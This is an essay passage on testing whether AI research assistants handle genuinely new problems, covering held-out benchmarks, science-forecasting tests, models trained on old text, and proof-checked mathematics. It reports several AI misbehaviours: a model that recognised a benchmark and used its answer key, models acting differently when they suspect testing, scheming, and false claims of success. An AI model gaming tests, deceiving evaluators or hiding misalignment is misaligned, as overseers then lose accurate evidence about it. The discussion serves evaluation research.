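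Hubinger also expects the characters a model can play to change as models improve. A weak model can act like a robot from a film, but it is bad at acting like a real superintelligence, so training doesn't reward that role. A stronger model may earn more reward by acting like a superintelligence than like a film robot, and a misaligned superintelligence character would be much better at hiding its misalignment. So a character chosen by today's training may not survive further training, even if it carries over well to new questions today. Hubinger is most worried about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which rewards gaining money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20 to 25 per cent, and in late 2025 he still considered it the greatest concern and one that developers had hardly encountered.

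Rare failures are also more harmful when models are more capable. *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, notes that Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far by a significant margin, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can watch an AI system fail and try again on what he calls safe inputs, where it has no real opportunity to seize power or escape control. They cannot safely test what it would do on dangerous inputs, where it does have such an opportunity. He would first make sure that the system follows instructions on safe inputs and is not faking good behaviour there. Researchers would then study how its behaviour generalises between different safe inputs until they could predict how it would behave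 on dangerous ones, where the instructions would have to rule out any attempt to take control.

Carlsmith's distinction shows that a new question isn't necessarily dangerous. If an assistant is wrong about an unfamiliar polymer, people can usually discover and correct the error later. The laboratory's question about the stronger model is unusual because a dishonest yes could lead the laboratory to deploy a deceptive system. For most novel research, developers can therefore collect evidence about conduct by letting the assistant try and checking afterwards. The strict standard applies to the minority of cases where a mistake can't be undone.

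Another proposal is to reduce the shift by training models on the kinds of decision that matter most, such as whether to evade human control, in many different contexts, instead of hoping that good behaviour in small tasks extends to those decisions. The CoinRun results support this, since a few levels with the coin elsewhere made a large difference. Research on emergent misalignment supports it too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the misalignment, and variety may strengthen good training in the same way.

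But broad training can teach the wrong lesson. A model may have separate concepts for honesty and for honesty only when somebody can check, and examples that people have checked fit both. Artificial scenarios can also teach a model to recognise tests. Leike reports that Anthropic found a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and that after Anthropic removed it, the model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Some high-stakes decisions are also hard to simulate convincingly.

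Research judgement may be the hardest part to train. Leike reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on methods for supervising hard tasks without clear answers and made little progress, though he thinks much of alignment research can do without such methods. Hubinger suggests testing models on records of what researchers inside the laboratories ask their assistants to do, because good conduct matters most on these requests. He acknowledges that even these past requests differ systematically from what researchers will ask next.

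## Held-out tests built from recent research

To approximate a test on future discoveries, examiners can check whether a model reaches, or at least predicts, results from after its knowledge cutoff.

Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, applies this idea to alignment research. Clymer, who was first author on the GENIES study, was answering critics who expect automated alignment research to be "slop", which one commenter defines as work with faults so subtle that it is hard to tell from good work. Clymer proposes training agents on questions that people can grade, rewarding them for responding to evidence and for identifying what they don't know. Clymer hopes the agents will then keep improving their beliefs about questions nobody can grade. To check whether their skill carries over, developers would keep alignment research from 2020 to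 2025 out of the training data and see how much of it the agents discover.

Clymer offers this as a test of skill only. An agent could rediscover five years of results and still flatter its users on questions they can't check, so Clymer wants separate research to rule out serious misalignment. The test is also expensive, because developers have to train a new model on text that excludes the withheld work. It is cheaper to test an existing model on results that appeared after its training cutoff.

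### Building the test

A model's official cutoff is only approximate. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so training data usually covers the last months before the cutoff less fully than earlier periods. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese trained on texts up to 1840 and reports how improbable chronicles of successive years were under the model. The improbability rose gradually, starting before 1840, partly because the court chronicles that dominated the later training material stopped in 1820. Comparing results from just before and just after a cutoff may therefore show too small a difference.

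The examiner also needs a rule for choosing results and a reliable date for each one. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. The researchers took natural science results from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and AI results from lists of popular papers and records of benchmark scores. Journal articles often appear as preprints months earlier, so the researchers searched several databases for the date each one first became public.

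Leaks can come from the training data, web searches or the question itself. Wu and colleagues removed newly coined method names and acronyms from their questions because a name can reveal the idea. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) roughly measures how much exposure to the literature helps. Models had to identify the earlier technologies that a new one depended on, and they typically scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the paper came from before their training cutoff. That effect is small, but leaks could matter more in a test of rediscovery, where a single sentence can contain the whole answer.

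Setting the question without giving away the idea is harder. "Why does this training method reduce lying?" reveals that the method works. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary. A model that has read about a discovery may still recognise the puzzle version, so this approach works best together with a cutoff.

Even when a test question is well disguised, the model can infer from it that there is something to find. John Sous, a Yale physicist quoted in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem. He thinks interesting physics starts earlier, when people encounter something confusing and build a model to explain it. The person who writes the test question may have already done that part of the work.

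Predictions are simple to score because the examiner compares them with what happened, but scoring rediscovery requires deciding whether a different solution also counts. Experts should take the test too. If they do no better than the model, the evidence available at the time may not have been enough to answer the question. These experts must not already know the results, so they become harder to find every month.

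### Predicting which experiment will work

The laboratory in the running example wants to know whether a training method will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of prediction in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave a model descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, and asked it which would do better on a given set of benchmarks.

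The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contained at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper's experiments, so differences between laboratories wouldn't affect the comparison. Students checked the pairs against the original papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11 to 2.5 per cent. The model could look up only papers from before the cutoff.

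Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got 52 per cent right, and more advanced models of the time, such as o3, did about as well as guessing. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, which raised its accuracy to 77 per cent. The same training raised the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45 to 54 per cent, which suggests that the pairs don't contain an obvious clue that any model could learn.

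This result counts against the strong claim about skill, because patterns in past experiments carried over to ideas that nobody had published when the model's training data ended. But GPT-4.1, which did well on many benchmarks, was no better than chance at this task until it was trained for it. Good scores on general benchmarks therefore don't establish that an assistant can predict experiments, and a laboratory should first check that it can before asking it to.

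Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing. On 45 pairs from their own field, the majority vote of five experts was right 22 times and the system was right 29 times. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact raised the experts' score only to 27. The samples are small, and each expert spent only about nine minutes on a question, so the ranking is uncertain. The results show more clearly that the experts found the task very hard.

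The cleanest part of the study used unpublished ideas, half written by an AI agent and half by human experts. Researchers had spent about 103 hours implementing each one. The system predicted 21 of 33 outcomes correctly, or 64 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The lower score may reflect chance, a different mix of ideas, or some dependence on features of published papers.

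To look for such features, the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of losing ideas, which made little difference. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of possible shortcuts, such as preferring more mathematical ideas. Across the 289 that they could test, accuracy averaged 81 per cent when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69 per cent when it didn't. The system therefore relied partly on such shortcuts but was right well over half the time without their help.

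However, the model could not give useful reasons for its predictions. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48 per cent. A laboratory using the more accurate version would get a yes or no without an explanation, so it could check the answer against past results but could not examine the reasoning.

An earlier test, BrainBench, asked models to distinguish real abstracts of neuroscience papers from copies with altered results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that the models did better than experts. Wen and colleagues consider that task easy, since even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80 per cent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports their own approach, reporting that small models fine-tuned to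 compare ideas in language processing matched or beat much larger general models.

### Forecasting in eight sciences

CUSP covers a wider range of research. Wu and colleagues turned their events into 17,429 questions of four kinds. Models had to say whether a specified advance would happen by a certain date, choose the method that would make it possible, propose a method of their own, or predict when the advance would become public. The table gives results for three of the six models on events after their cutoffs. All three now have stronger successors.

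| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the method (guessing gives 25%) | 79% | 70% | 53% |
| Say whether it will happen (guessing gives 50%) | 49% | 53% | 52% |
| Propose a method (out of 10) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Predict the date (median error) | 6.5 months late | 13 months late | 26 months late |

Wu and colleagues conclude that being good at scientific reasoning doesn't reliably make a model good at scientific forecasting. The models could often recognise the method that worked but couldn't tell whether an advance would happen. Always answering no would have scored 57 per cent on the yes-or-no questions, better than any of the models.

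One of these questions shows why the low scores are hard to interpret. Scientists found drugs that act on an opioid receptor in an unusual way and strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing effects on breathing and the heart. The question was whether a method would show this by December 2025. GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is sensible for almost any detailed finding, but the questions aren't a random sample of possible findings. The examiner either took the claim from a real paper or altered it, and answering correctly depends partly on guessing which.

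A comparison across the cutoff supports this doubt. GPT-5.4 scored 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions about events before its cutoff, almost the same as on later events, so newness can't be the main reason for its low score. On the choice of method, scores after the cutoff were lower by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These drops are small, but the models may have retained little from many of the earlier papers.

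In a study of 100 events in AI, people scored 73 per cent on the yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o scored 52.5 per cent with the same background material. This suggests that the format alone doesn't explain the model's low score. On the choice of method, people scored 67 per cent and GPT-4o 40 per cent. But people took the test after many of the events had happened. Although Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, half-remembered news could still have helped them. GPT-4o also scored far below GPT-5.4 on the choice of method in the full test, so the study doesn't show how people compare with the best models.

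On the open-ended questions, graders gave GPT-5.4's proposals only 3.3 out of 10 for matching what scientists did, while the six models scored between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility. A proposal could solve the problem by another route and still get a low mark for matching, so somebody would have to try it to find out whether it works.

The predicted dates are late partly because of how the researchers chose the events. Every event in CUSP had happened by March 2026. A forecaster might correctly think that an advance could come at any time in the next five years, but CUSP includes the advance only if it came early, which makes the forecast look too late. Questions set before anyone knows the answer avoid this bias, and Wu and colleagues have started a collection of them, called the Time Capsule. In April 2026, they asked when AI agents would score 83 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer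 use. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. Selection can't explain that error, though it is only one case.

Wu and colleagues also tried to separate missing knowledge from poor forecasting. On a sample of 500 events, they let the models search for material from before the cutoff, and then search without restriction. For GPT-5.4's date predictions, where a perfect score is 1, the restricted search added 0.07 and the unrestricted search added a further 0.44. They treat the larger gain as a measure of what the model could not forecast from existing knowledge. But unrestricted search can find the published answer, so even an ideal forecaster would score higher with it.

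It is more worrying for anyone relying on an assistant that a model can give trustworthy confidence estimates for one kind of question about an event and misleading ones for another. On the choice of method, GPT-5.4's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average, but all the models were overconfident on the yes-or-no questions, with average gaps of 16 to 31 points. The laboratory would need to check whether its assistant's confidence matches its accuracy on the kinds of questions the laboratory asks.

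### Models that stop in the past

A few months' research may contain nothing very surprising. To test for larger discoveries, some researchers train models only on old text. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested training one on material up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. *The Einstein Test* sets out a formal procedure in which developers submit their system's design and training method before a committee chooses a historical breakthrough. The system receives a curated collection of everything people knew before that breakthrough.

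Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (*Science and Technology Daily*, China), summarises a *Nature* report on the first attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then described to it the photoelectric effect and the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but didn't connect the observations.

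In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They tested it on programming in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades later. After seeing examples, the model could write some correct programs, but only ones that were a single line long or made small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus.

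These failures are weak evidence about today's assistants, because the models are much smaller and were trained on worse text. In one experiment, training on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on texts transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues control for size by training a "modern twin", a model of the same design, on text from the web. If both models fail to find relativity from the same starting facts, the result is weak evidence about the effect of an early cutoff. The model trained on old texts did much worse than its twin at programming because of what it had read.

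Leaks are also worse than one might expect, because old books have modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries record some dates wrongly. The 1930 model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany despite a filter designed to catch such material. Researchers can look for leaks by asking a model about dated events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 to test for knowledge from after the model's cutoff. But a model might pass such a test and still have been trained on a modern footnote about the discovery in the held-out test.

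Withholding a single idea gives the experimenter more control. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tests whether small models can discover the number zero when their arithmetic training leaves it out. They could not at test time, even after training on ordinary text. But models with language training needed only about half as many examples to learn zero as models without it. Even a few experiments of a new kind may therefore help an assistant a lot.

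Testing models with a series of training cutoffs would show how performance changes as problems get further past the cutoff. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides such a series for scientific text, with a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025. The researchers rebuilt even the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, using only material available at the time. These models fill in missing words and can't carry out research. A similar series of research assistants could show whether skill falls steadily as problems get newer or drops suddenly when a field changes its methods, but training a frontier model for every year would be expensive.

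Using unpublished work is an easier way to protect a test of current assistants against leaks. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, describes 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each take a leading expert nearly a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The physicists at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found mistakes in their own. Turning off internet access made little difference.

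Astra's score shows that a problem can be new to an assistant and still well within its ability. But those problems required known methods and had definite answers. On FrontierPhysics, where agents had to plan and carry out whole projects, the same model passed at most a fifth of its attempts. The comparison suggests that the amount of unstructured work matters more than whether anyone has published the answer.

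### The problems that people did not solve

Like the projects in FrontierPhysics, held-out problems are ones that people have already solved and usually thought worth publishing, but a laboratory may most need help with problems that people tried and abandoned.

Suppose a field works on 1,000 problems and people solve 300 of them. An assistant could solve 60 per cent of those 300 but only 10 per cent of the other 700. It would score 60 per cent on a held-out test built from the solved problems, but its success rate over the whole field would be 25 per cent. The test could also underestimate the assistant's success rate if its strengths differ from people's and it can solve many problems they couldn't. Results on the solved problems alone can't show whether the test overestimates or underestimates that rate.

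Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers. If a laboratory registers 1,000 open questions today, some will have answers in two years, and the laboratory can count those that do not. The laboratory can also pay for experiments regardless of their prospects. In Wen and colleagues' study, researchers tested unpublished ideas this way and recorded the results whether or not the ideas worked. At 103 hours per idea, 200 such results would take more than 20,000 hours of expert work, or about ten years for one person. Agents that run experiments could reduce this work, provided that people trust their reports.

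Neither remedy helps with questions that stay unanswered. If people can check a solution once it exists, developers can give the assistant an open problem directly. For what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, an examiner may be unsure whether a finished answer is correct.

### When a model recognises the test

Held-out tests can also mislead because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed that the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, were extremely specific and combined many conditions, unlike ordinary requests. The model guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

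Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, use this case to ask which conclusions survive when a model can recognise a test. Let P_T be the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and P_D the rate on the same tasks in conditions like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

ED = P_T − P_D.

Suppose a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and its developer accepts a rate of up to 10 per cent. If other evidence suggests that the differential (the rate in tests minus the rate in use) is −20 percentage points, the estimated rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25 per cent, which is above the developer's limit even though the test result was below it.

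The examiner has to measure each condition separately, because an average across both can't show the difference between them. A model that is always honest in tests and never in use has the same average as one that is honest half the time in both.

Models recognise tests often enough for it to matter. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found signs of this recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26 per cent of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16 per cent of cases in a destructive-coding test, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Models mention their suspicions less often; Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment test.

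Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's covert misbehaviour increased when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and decreased when they added such reasoning.

If an assistant derives a correct result that it could not have looked up, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues count claims of this kind as stable. Claims about conduct, such as how often an assistant reports its failures honestly, are much weaker, because the assistant may report more honestly when it suspects a test. An assistant could also hide its skill, so a low score on a test it recognises doesn't prove that the skill is missing.

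A commenter on Clymer's post raises a version of this problem specific to research. A capable assistant may be able to tell original research from work that people already know how to evaluate, and behave well only on the latter. To prevent this, developers would have to restrict its knowledge so much that it might be useless for many kinds of research.

A recent knowledge cutoff is a partial answer. An assistant that knows everything up to last December can't tell from its own knowledge whether somebody solved a problem in January, and it has all the background it needs for useful work. But the form of the question can still reveal that it is a test, as it did in BrowseComp. The examiner could therefore copy the style and files of real requests and mix the held-out problems with ordinary work. This would make the test harder to recognise, but it wouldn't prove that the assistant treats it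 as real.

### A worked design

Suppose the laboratory decides to measure how much a problem's newness hurts its assistant's performance. It picks a date after the assistant's training cutoff and draws 200 later results at random from a list of machine-learning papers and completed internal projects, including failures. For each result, a researcher describes the problem as it stood before the work began. An expert who doesn't know the result then tries to guess it from the wording alone, and the laboratory rewrites any description that reveals it. The laboratory splits the problems into 100 that took people less than a month and 100 that took longer.

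The laboratory also writes 200 easier problems of familiar kinds, with new details so that the assistant can't have memorised the answers. It matches them to the held-out set by the time they take people. They are easier only in that known methods are enough to solve them. Suppose the assistant solves 60 of the 100 shorter problems and 20 of the 100 longer ones. If newness costs nothing, it should solve about the same number of held-out problems:

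100 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2 = 80.

Both totals are subject to chance. If the problems are independent, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of about nine, so 95 per cent of chance differences will be within 17 or 18. Before anyone runs the held-out test, the laboratory preregisters that it will treat a score from 63 to 97 as agreement. This stops people from arguing afterwards that they had expected a disappointing score.

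With 200 results, the test can detect only fairly large effects. If newness reduces the number of successes from 80 to 50, the score will fall below the range about nine times in ten. If the number falls only to 60, this will happen about six times in ten. Problems from the same subfield tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the test even less sensitive.

A score of 78 would be good evidence that the assistant's skill carries over to recent problems of the kind people can solve. It would support relying on the assistant for similar work next year, with less confidence if the field changes quickly. It would be weak evidence of how the assistant would do on problems that people abandoned.

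A score of 45 would show that the assistant is worse at new problems than its results on the easier ones suggested, and the laboratory would then look for the reason. If the assistant does much better when it can search papers from before the cutoff, it lacked background knowledge. If it fails mostly on work that introduced a new kind of method, novelty itself is the more likely cause. A score of 120 should make the laboratory suspect leaks before it accepts the result.

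Testing one assistant can't show whether the same relationship holds for others. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined how well scores on one benchmark predict scores on another. With only six or seven models in common, the comparison could reliably detect only slope changes of about 25 per cent or more. Detecting a 10 per cent change would take roughly 23 to 31 models. These figures come from other benchmarks, but they suggest that a handful of assistants would be too few to establish a general rule.

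The same test can measure how often the assistant falsely claims success. If it solves 80 of the 200 problems, the laboratory can count the false claims among the 120 failures. If there were none, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That limit applies only to the test, and the rate could be higher in ordinary use if the assistant behaves better when it recognises that it is being evaluated.

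The laboratory could also include past versions of its own question, asking whether a method developed on weaker models still worked on the stronger ones that came later. If the assistant predicts 30 of 40 such cases correctly, its true accuracy on them is probably between 60 and 86 per cent. But the answer key comes from people's measurements of the stronger models. If a method taught a model to hide its lies and nobody noticed, the key would list the method as a success, and an assistant that correctly predicted the failure would be marked wrong.

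## Live research whose results can be checked

People write the answer key for a held-out test, so any mistakes they make in it lead to grading errors. Live research has no answer key, but some fields don't need one because people can check a finished answer far more easily than they could have found it.

*FrontierMath*, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has a section of problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI set them. Each comes with a program that can tell whether a proposed solution is right. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can check a candidate in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but finding one is much harder. Across the problems, Epoch AI reports estimated solution times from a few weeks of full-time human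 work to as much as ten years.

Research problems with checkable results are an exception to premise 2 of the argument from novelty, which is that tests consist of questions whose answers somebody already knows. An examiner must be able to mark an answer, but for some questions can do so without knowing the answer beforehand.

### When a check can replace trust

Suppose each of an assistant's answers is correct with probability p. A check accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

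p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If f is zero, this equals 1 for any p above zero. The assistant's skill and honesty then don't matter to anyone deciding whether to believe an accepted answer. A laboratory could safely use such answers even from an assistant it distrusts.

If the check accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers (f), the reliability of an accepted answer depends on p, the probability that the assistant is right. An accepted answer is 99 per cent likely to be correct when p is 90 per cent, but only 56 per cent likely when p is 6 per cent. Novelty makes p hard to estimate, which is most harmful when the check is weak.

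Repeated attempts can also raise the effective value of f. An assistant that submits 50 wrong answers to a check with an f of 5 per cent has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, if the check's errors are independent. Yudkowsky raises this concern about any process that selects for a system's unusual states. A check therefore has to reject wrong answers that the assistant finds by searching for one that passes, as well as the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

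### The mathematics of 2026

Proof checkers come closest to an f of zero. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a program to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The checker applies the same rules to every theorem, so it works as well on new kinds of problems as on old ones.

Mathematics is also where AI systems have done the most new research. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. He or she counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI systems and people working closely with them. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

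Companies choose which successes to announce, so the announced problems could be ones that happen to suit AI systems. A ranking based on the literature avoids this bias. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, also avoids it, because people had named it in advance as the result to watch for. Yudkowsky makes this point in a comment that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude in November 2026. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

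Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof confirmed what they expected. Two other results went against expert opinion, which makes them better evidence that a system can do more than repeat the views in its training data.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Nobody could find a method with an exponent below 2, and computer scientists came to assume that none exists. They made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Researchers then argued that many other problems probably have no fast method either, because a fast method for any of them would also give one for 3SUM or all-pairs shortest paths.

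Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP, which is enough because the hypotheses ruled out any improvement in the exponent. The improvements have no practical use, since the one for 3SUM would halve the number of steps only for a list of about 10^376 numbers.

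Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem about finding triangles in a lopsided kind of network, and had mostly used the conversion to argue that the triangle problem was hard. Claude's algorithm solves the triangle problem quickly, so the same conversion now gives faster methods for the other two problems. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) traces the main new step to modified versions of techniques from 1981 and 1982. The literature therefore contained most of what the solution needed, but also a widespread belief that there was no solution, which an assistant asked only for its opinion might well have repeated.

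The other result concerns multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers). The school method takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October, OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). On November 24, it released a proof that 9/4 is the exact value. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, by therandomarchivist, describes this proof and eight other papers.

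In the matrix result, showing that the exponent is at most 9/4 requires only one method that achieves it, but showing that it is no lower requires a proof that rules out every possible method. Luck in a long search over candidates can't explain such a proof. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, which settle a general claim with a single case, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

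These results refute the strong claim about skill, at least in mathematics, because good performance on known problems carried over to problems that no one had been able to solve. Techniques also carried over between distant subjects. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometrical shape with an object from another field. He found the trick, and two papers that had relied on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

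### How often the systems fail

On October 6, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems, all from one unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems posed.

A low success rate can still be valuable if the correct answers can be identified. Solving 6 per cent of a long list of famous open problems would be an exceptional record for a mathematician, but an adviser who is right 6 per cent of the time is useless to anyone who can't tell which answers are right. This also explains how the mathematical record can be consistent with the low pass rates on FrontierPhysics, where an agent has to get a particular project right and can't wait to see which of 4,000 projects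 turns out well.

OpenAI's agents may have known when they had failed and said so, but the company has not released data on the problems the model couldn't solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those problems needed a new kind of idea, or how often the model submitted a wrong proof instead of admitting it had failed. Knowing how often it did so would be valuable evidence about its conduct. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open, so the run resembled the tests with impossible tasks on a much larger scale.

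The record in mathematics may also be a poor guide to other subjects. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to anything that people can definitely test. These views are fairly close. Where a program can mark answers, developers can use the marks as rewards in training, which gives a model a lot of practice. In a field without a reliable check, models lack both this practice and the protection against wrong answers. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about such a field than the difficulty of the theorems might suggest.

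### What a proof checker leaves open

Nobody has read all of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* gives its length as 250,000 pages. Understanding AI reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers, and that it could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug.

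People still need to read the statement of the theorem. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, calls Lean robust but warns that users have to make sure it is proving what they intended. If somebody asks an agent whether x³ + y³ = z³ has a solution in whole numbers but forgets to exclude zero, the agent can answer with 0, 1 and 1. Lean will accept that answer, even though it doesn't settle the intended question.

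Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of opening in November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that the site's own activity page lists valid proofs of wrongly stated questions. Mathematicians can compare the short formal statement of a famous conjecture with the original, but for thousands of obscure problems somebody has to repeat that comparison thousands of times. An agent that earns credit for accepted proofs has no reason to point out a faulty statement.

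Many results also lack a formal proof. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate, while Hindustan Times counted 127, or about a third. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, and 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. thezvi reports that all three withdrawn papers came from the group without Lean proofs. Three cases are too few to measure an error rate, but this is the pattern one would expect if formal checking catches errors.

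Human checking can be strong even without Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the 3SUM proof before they published it, which would have been difficult if the proof had a serious gap. Chan and colleagues then found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM that doesn't use matrix multiplication, and extended the result from three numbers to any fixed odd number. Their argument would probably not have shared a subtle error in Claude's.

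Checking that a proof is valid doesn't show where its ideas came from. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested the model might have drawn on that academic's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Concern about credit is also part of why Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, didn't use AI during the almost 12 years he spent on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He worried that a model might produce a proof without giving due credit.

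What a proof shows about an AI system's skill also depends on who supplied the ideas. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis before Claude took over, and Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. OpenAI says that nearly every paper in its October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, considers such claims unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Outsiders can therefore be certain of a theorem but unsure how good the system is at finding theorems by itself.

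Finally, people may accept a result without understanding it. Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called it outrageous that Alpöge released a proof without fully understanding it. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that a human solver's thought process is often more valuable than the solution. A lack of understanding matters most when the answer to the next question can't be checked, because people would then have to rely on what they learned from earlier answers.

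### Scores from experiments

The laboratory can't state its question in Lean, because "this training method makes models honest" is a claim about how a model behaves. Researchers usually check such claims by experiment. Anthropic has tested how well agents do alignment research when every idea is scored by experiment.

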